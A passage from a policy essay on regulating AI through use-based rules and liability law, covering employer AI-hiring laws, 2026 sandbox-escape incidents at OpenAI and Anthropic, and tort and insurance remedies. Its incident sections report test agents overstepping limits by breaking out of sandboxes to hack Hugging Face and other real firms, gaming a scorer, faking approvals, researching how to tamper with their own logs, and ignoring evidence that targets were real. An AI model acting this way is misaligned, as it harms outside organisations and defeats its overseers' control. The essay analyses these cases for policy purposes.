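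Even so, the reading isn't far-fetched. The EU's list expressly includes systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements", presumably because an employer can discriminate by showing an advertisement only to young men. But the EU's wording is narrower because it depends on what the system is intended for, which would cover a recruitment tool more clearly than an ordinary social media feed. Most of the duties also fall on the tool's provider, and a typical private employer wouldn't have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment.

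Ball and Ramakrishnan's wider point still holds despite the flaw. HB 1709 would have required employers to answer technical questions about systems they hadn't built, including some that even AI researchers might struggle to answer. Some businesses would have avoided AI altogether, and others would have left every decision about it to senior management, although new general-purpose technologies tend to spread better when many people can experiment with them.

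### New York City counts the audits

Local Law 144 is much more modest. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers tested what a job seeker could learn from the audits and notices. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for those of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students had up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask what they had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers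 advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The count doesn't establish that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have used them in a way the law doesn't cover, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of its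 New York City hiring to comply, and a count of audits would miss that effect. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The EU's rule on exemptions avoids part of this problem, because a provider that decides its listed system isn't high-risk has to register it and keep its reasons on file.

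The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

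These employers may have had a rational motive for not publishing. Local Law 144 requires them to publish the figures but doesn't prohibit biased tools, and a bad figure could help somebody sue for discrimination under other laws. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the strongest reason not to publish. The researchers couldn't prove that this happened, but the published ratios are what one would expect if it did.

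More audits appeared later, but when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find by November 2024, about 16 months after the law took effect, they had only 44 reports. Applicants who hear nothing back have little reason to suspect an algorithm, and in September 2024 the city agency responsible for enforcement said it had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

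The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work in December 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

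Those 32 companies had all published audits. The agency had therefore been checking only employers that at least tried to comply, and not those that had published nothing, where the worst violations would presumably be. *Null Compliance* partly excuses the agency on the grounds that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it could have done so and rarely did. The agency blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to study why it received so few complaints, though it is hard to see how it could find evidence of widespread violations without doing either.

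### Narrower rules

Some newer rules target a narrower use or a particular harm. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Unlike New York City's law, the Illinois law prohibits the discrimination itself, so an employer can't comply by publishing a bad result.

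California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone is narrower still. A dismissed worker knows that the dismissal happened and when, unlike someone who never saw a job advertisement. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, partly because its notice requirements would have covered even harmless tools. The ban's weak point is the word "alone", because an employer could have a manager approve whatever the software recommends. A court would then have to decide whether the manager really made the decision.

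China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Under the draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025, a provider would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. A company can build these measures into its service, and an inspector can test whether they work. It will be harder to decide whether the rules apply to general chatbots that are merely friendly.

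The EU's amending law also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. Providers break it if they put a system on the market that is intended to make such material, or that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards suggested in the preamble include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A rule about one clearly defined use can therefore affect how a company develops its model, even though developing the underlying capability remains legal.

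### How light is a use-based law?

The best European evidence on cost comes from a small duty that did take effect. From February 2025, the AI Act required every provider and user of AI systems to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 amendment weakened this to taking measures to support their understanding. According to its preamble, the original duty had burdened smaller enterprises in particular. The trouble caused by this training requirement makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about impact assessments more credible, because even a cheap duty becomes expensive when it applies to every business that uses AI.

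a16z could fairly object that this record is not a test of what it proposed. The firm asked governments to punish harmful uses under laws that apply to any technology, and most of the paperwork in Colorado's original law and HB 1709 was due before anyone had been harmed. Illinois and the new Texas law are closer to its position. But they still need enforcement. New York City struggled to check 32 companies that had published their audits, and proving that an employer's private software discriminates is harder than reading a report on a website.

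Even a perfectly enforced list of regulated uses would not cover much of what developers do. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Its list of high-risk uses would not have covered the OpenAI evaluation in which agents attacked outside targets.

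## Which dangers arise before anyone uses the product?

The main objection to use-based rules is that an AI developer can cause harm before it has any customers. People supported this argument mostly with hypothetical examples until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computers.

### A hidden fault, a stolen secret and a private model

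One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that acquires a dangerous tendency during training and keeps it after release. A use-based rule could catch some of these faults. For example, it might require the hospital to compare the triage tool's rankings with a nurse's, which would expose a tool that regularly ranked heart attack patients last. But it would probably miss a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, and a hospital that did find one couldn't retrain the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that it makes little sense to rely on rules for users when the danger is an AI system that blackmails or defrauds them.

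Rules on how AI is used wouldn't help with a stolen algorithm, because the harm would come from whatever the thief built with it, perhaps in another country. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but they would have to describe them in advance, and the description might give secrets away. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to guard their secrets, but they would suffer only part of the harm if a hostile government used a stolen algorithm to build a dangerous system.

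The closest real case so far is less serious, because it reportedly involved people using a model without permission rather than copying it or learning how to build it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. Within days, a handful of unauthorised people were reportedly using it through a contractor's system (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic said it was investigating. A use-based rule could have partly covered this case, because the model already had customers, and the law could require them and their contractors to control access.

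A developer can also keep a model for itself. A rule on trading could partly cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's trading example, but they also describe a danger that comes from combining models. A company might have a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone but dangerous when they work together, and a rule about either model's customers wouldn't address that danger.

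The most important private use today is probably AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses its own models to develop new ones. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The models responsible were unreleased, and people still directed the research. Employees using the most capable model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

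Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The assessment isn't evidence that internal deployment has hurt anyone, but it does suggest that a model can greatly speed up the development of its successors while it has no customers and no regulated use.

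### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Some tasks appear to have been impossible by accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

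Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

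The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents had not needed to break into another company.

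Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One described it as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and didn't take part. Another hesitated because the task didn't authorise an attack on a real company, then continued when a fellow agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report says the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has a commercial version, played a smaller part. Both models were being tested at the time, but the trouble had started earlier, in training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet, and tried to break through the restrictions. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet.

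Hugging Face suffered the most. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. Later, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led its staff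 to investigate, and a day later they connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the shared service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

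The public knows all this because OpenAI chose to publish it and to let outsiders investigate. As Platformer notes, the company had no obligation to reveal so much. Three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore good estimates, not exact counts. OpenAI could redact the researchers' report, though METR says the company removed nothing important without a note in the report.

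### Anthropic checks its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

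In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, and found no other incidents as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model.

| Model under test | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
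|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
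| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually accepted that the company was real and stopped |

In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the setup. In July, Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A model has less reason to hold back if it treats its surroundings as fictional.

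By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. They also found that the internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually kept attacking when they reran that part of the test.

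In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time, which is better but still poor. Before doing harm, these models always said they believed they were in a simulation, which was true this time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often they would attack a real company. Anthropic's earlier safety checks had given no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

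### Were these just products that weren't ready?

Huang's complaint about unready products doesn't fit these cases. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were in tests meant to be run before release. Huang told Ezra Klein, "Don't ship the product". That is good advice for a company with a dangerous product, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never shipped the model.

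Huang makes a stronger point about containment. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Klein the Hugging Face incident revealed two engineering problems. He said testers must isolate their agents properly, and developers must teach agents which ways of reaching a goal are off limits. Huang also said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI developers put 80 percent into making their models more capable. He expects that balance to reverse and supports outside safety auditors.

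He is largely right about Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking that a computer is disconnected is ordinary engineering.

OpenAI's case is harder for him. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Better isolation and monitoring would still have helped. OpenAI had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't been running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and paused some training while it did so.

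A sealed laboratory may need thicker walls to test a more powerful engine, but an AI agent that is good at finding flaws in software may find them in the software that contains it. The better the model gets at the skill being tested, the harder it becomes to test safely. Developers also can't leave all the usual safeguards on, because then they wouldn't learn what the model could do without them.

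Even if sealed testing is ordinary engineering, someone has to decide whether the containment is good enough. OpenAI decided on 7 July that its containment was, after finding and repairing a serious breach, and was proved wrong within a day. This shows that a competent company with every reason to avoid embarrassment can misjudge its own containment, though it doesn't prove that a government inspector would have done better.

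### Which rules would have applied?

A rule limited to released products wouldn't have covered the OpenAI prototype or the internal model at Anthropic. Customers can use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a regulator could have examined that version thoroughly and still missed the danger in the laboratory version. In a test that OpenAI devised after the incident, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

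Supporters of use-based regulation could answer that testing an agent's hacking skills is itself a risky use of AI, so the law could require anyone who does it to isolate and monitor the agent. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic, and the outside company that built Anthropic's tests. It would be easier to write than a rule for all AI development, and it would not affect most developers.

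But it wouldn't have covered the first warning signs. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet, and another that left a message for other agents a few days later was looking for a file about proteins. Neither was in a cybersecurity test. To cover them, legislators would have to regulate office work and biology whenever a capable agent did them in training, and the list of regulated uses would soon amount to a rule about training capable agents.

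### How serious was the damage?

There is a reasonable case against overstating the seriousness of these incidents. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and OpenAI's customers lost no data. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and one of his employees, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody was physically hurt in any of the incidents, and human hackers regularly do more harm.

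The tests were also unusual, because the models had instructions to attack something, ran with reduced safeguards and sometimes faced impossible tasks. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, and it found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions. But they too were mostly trying to pass a test, and neither company's models acted like an AI system that plans to take over the world.

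Misconfiguration and bad luck explain much of what happened, but not all of it. An open internet connection gave Claude Mythos 5 the opportunity to attack a real company. That doesn't explain why the model went ahead despite so many signs that the company was real. The damage was limited, but not because anyone had it under control. Activity at Hugging Face fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR couldn't determine, and OpenAI didn't begin shutting down the tests until a week later.

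The incidents are good evidence for legally requiring developers to isolate and monitor powerful agents during training and testing, and to report escapes quickly. They are much weaker evidence for licensing every large model, since a licence to release a model wouldn't by itself have made the tests secure.

They are also weak evidence of how common such escapes are. Four incidents among 481 million transcripts is a tiny rate, but most of those transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A developer that never searched, or that searched and didn't report what it found, would appear to have had no incidents.

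## Would existing law and liability be enough?

General law could cover some of the accidents that use-based rules miss, because a developer that carelessly harms a stranger may owe damages even if it has no customers and has broken no AI statute. Huang relies on this argument. He told Ezra Klein that "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it", according to Tom's Hardware.

Lina Khan starts from the same premise. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, from 2021 to 2025. In an article written after President Trump met AI executives in late September 2026, Khan complained that the executives talk as if no laws applied to them. She listed laws that already do, including product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law, and urged state and federal enforcers to hold AI executives accountable for the recent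 break-ins immediately.

Huang thinks applying those laws is enough, while Khan sees it as the first step. She says Congress will also need to legislate, and asks it to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up companies that control a critical technology together with its inputs and distribution. Such breakups could affect Nvidia, which makes the main input and now distributes models through Hugging Face. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, also wants new safety laws in addition to existing ones.

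The Trump administration's position is closer to Huang's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

### Suing over a break-in

The Hugging Face attack is a fairly simple test of this claim because OpenAI was running its own agents and had no customer to blame. Cases involving a customer are more complicated. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major provider's contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A victim who never signed the contract could still sue the provider, but the contract may determine whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays.

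Negligence is probably the best claim. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Keith lists these elements in *Panel* (2026), a report on a discussion in Washington. OpenAI's published account would help Hugging Face prove inadequate precautions and causation, because it records early warnings and an estimate that better monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in. Injury could be harder to prove, because many American courts won't compensate a stranger for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the cost of investigating and repairing servers may count as a purely financial loss.

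A court would also have to decide what precautions were reasonable. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks negligence law can push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But negligence is harder to prove while the industry is still working out what good practice is. Another professor, Anat Lior, says courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding the software, for instance when a self-driving car runs a red light. That works because the rule about red lights is well known, but there is no agreed standard yet for how secure a sandbox must be.

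In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if even a careful developer can't make its agents safe. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss.

Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had been careful. If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however good the cage was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives this example in *Your AI Breaks It?* and is the best-known advocate of applying the same rule to frontier AI. American courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and very risky even when people are careful. Weil argues that training a frontier model is clearly uncommon, so the dispute would be about how much risk remains when developers are careful.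 Calo doubts that courts will agree if they consider AI socially useful.

Huang might not welcome the precedent of early aviation. Lawmakers imposed strict liability on it, according to law professor Bryan Choi, whom a New York Times editorial cites in DT Next's *Product liability*.

Product liability law is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. A claimant must usually show that a company sold or distributed a product with a defect or inadequate warnings, and OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the damage. Even for released chatbots, American courts haven't settled whether the software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but it didn't establish that the chatbot was defective, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

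OpenAI is contesting liability in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It has also argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In Europe, a new directive makes it easier from December 2026 to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, but only individuals can claim, not companies such as Hugging Face.

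Consumer protection law lets the FTC or a state attorney general sue without waiting for a victim to sue. A deception case requires a misleading claim, such as advertising an unsafe model as safe. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In the Hugging Face incident, the main victim was another company, and its users' public files were unharmed. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

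Intent is a bigger problem under computer-crime law than under other laws, even though computer-crime law seems the obvious choice. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. American agency law treats a program as a tool, so a company can't disown what it does as it might disown the acts of a disobedient employee. But that doesn't prove the company intended what the tool did.

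Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, also describes AI as a tool. If someone "tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That reasoning works when a tool does what it was told, but OpenAI never ordered an attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

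Some criminal statutes accept recklessness instead of intent, which might make it easier to prosecute a developer that knew its agents were escaping and left them running. Teachout says in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times) that enforcers should respond to a denial of intent by investigating what happened. They may find emails that contradict the denial.

### What enforcers have done so far

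The FTC began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express (*US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably consider harm from rogue systems. When it confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, it didn't say whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

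Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its jobs is to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 9 October the force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

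In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton sounds sure about liability for AI that hacks websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." But his group is also considering mandatory incident reporting, which suggests that he sees gaps in existing law. Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The Justice Department set up a separate task force in November, but it targets foreign actors and fraudsters who misuse American AI (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

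On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Texas also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in its consumer protection lawsuit (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). These cases mostly concern people who use chatbots, so they may not settle much about accidents in testing.

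Two other cases bear more directly on development. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, arguing that the company can't escape responsibility by saying an AI did it. OpenAI is fighting the case. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", Dickinson Wright reports. If he succeeds, a judge will be overseeing something close to a licence for AI development under an old consumer law. That would support Huang's claim that existing law is powerful, though Huang might object to this use of it.

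### When lawsuits work worse than rules

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when to rely on liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In his analysis, liability works worse than regulation when:

- the regulator knows more about the risk than the company does;
- the company can't pay for all the harm it might cause;
- the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, perhaps because victims can't tell who harmed them;
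- lawsuits cost more to run than regulation does.

The first condition mostly favours liability for AI. Developers know their own models better than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. Weil adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a jury sees how a system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand how it might fail. But a developer won't fix a sandbox leak it doesn't know about, however much it might owe.

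However, developers may escape lawsuits, which weakens the case for relying on liability. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker on its own, and two organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Liability also discourages developers from reporting incidents frankly, because their reports could be used as evidence against them. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem.

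It is less clear whether liability or regulation would be cheaper. Courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. But the regulator could be small, because there are so few frontier developers to supervise. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, which is closer to Khan's position than to Huang's.

### A trillion-dollar company and a ten-trillion-dollar disaster

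The most serious problem is that a company may not have enough money to pay what a court awards against it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion a year. Liability alone therefore justifies spending only a tenth of what the risk warrants. The developer would turn down a safeguard that cost $3 billion a year and removed the risk entirely, even though society would come out $7 billion a year ahead.

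The expected liability would probably be lower than $1 billion, because the victims might lose in court and a company that has just caused the worst industrial accident in history is unlikely to still be worth $1 trillion. If the victims had an even chance of winning, the expected liability would fall to $500 million.

Strict liability doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. Suppose a safeguard costs $800 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would save the developer only $500 million in expected damages, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. If courts counted this safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the developer all $1 billion of its expected damages. But courts would need to know which safeguards to demand, and Weil points out that negligence gives companies little reason to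 invent better ones.

Teachout says investors won't fund products that carry high liability. They might well avoid a company that expects to pay damages every year. But if a disaster bankrupted the company, their losses would be limited, as the developer's would be, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Developers may have other reasons not to cause a catastrophe, including that it would affect them too.

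None of this matters much for an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could pay for the damage, so the amount it owed would depend on what claimants could prove.

### Insurance, near misses and prison

Weil's first proposed fix is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer or investors agreed to cover the risk. In the example above, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year, and the developer would have the right incentive if its premium fell whenever it reduced the risk. But the insurer would have to measure that risk, which neither insurers nor regulators can do yet. The requirement would also need to start before deployment, since the OpenAI prototype was only being tested.

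Nobody could sell full cover for a $10 trillion disaster, because reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had well under $1 trillion of capital worldwide in 2025. Cover for smaller accidents is uncertain too. A developer's own cyber policy won't automatically pay for its agents' attacks on other companies, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes government measures to develop the market.

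The Washington panel also discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst disasters. A cap would make the judgment-proof problem official policy by excusing developers from paying damages above a set amount.

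His more original proposal is that if a catastrophe would bankrupt a company, courts should charge it for that risk when its system causes a smaller harm. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the victims, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages on top of compensation, which a large developer could pay.

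Those damages are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, though Weil says that state courts or legislatures could change that rule. The punitive damages also depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An estimate of 1 in 100 would make them $10 billion, while 1 in a million would make them $1 million. Weil replies that any regulator has to make the same estimate with less information. That is true, but a regulator can choose a cautious rule without putting an exact figure on the risk.

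The method also works only if near misses are frequent enough, as Weil accepts. The developer in the earlier example creates $10 billion of expected harm a year. If it had one near miss every 10 years, it would have to pay $100 billion for each. If it had one every 200 years, it would have to pay $2 trillion for each, twice what the company is worth. Some harms also never lead to a successful claim. If one company's published model helps rivals catch up, and the pressure makes another developer careless, courts are unlikely to hold the first company responsible.

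Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if the developers met the safety standards of a private body authorised by the government. That protection wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which didn't involve misuse by a customer.

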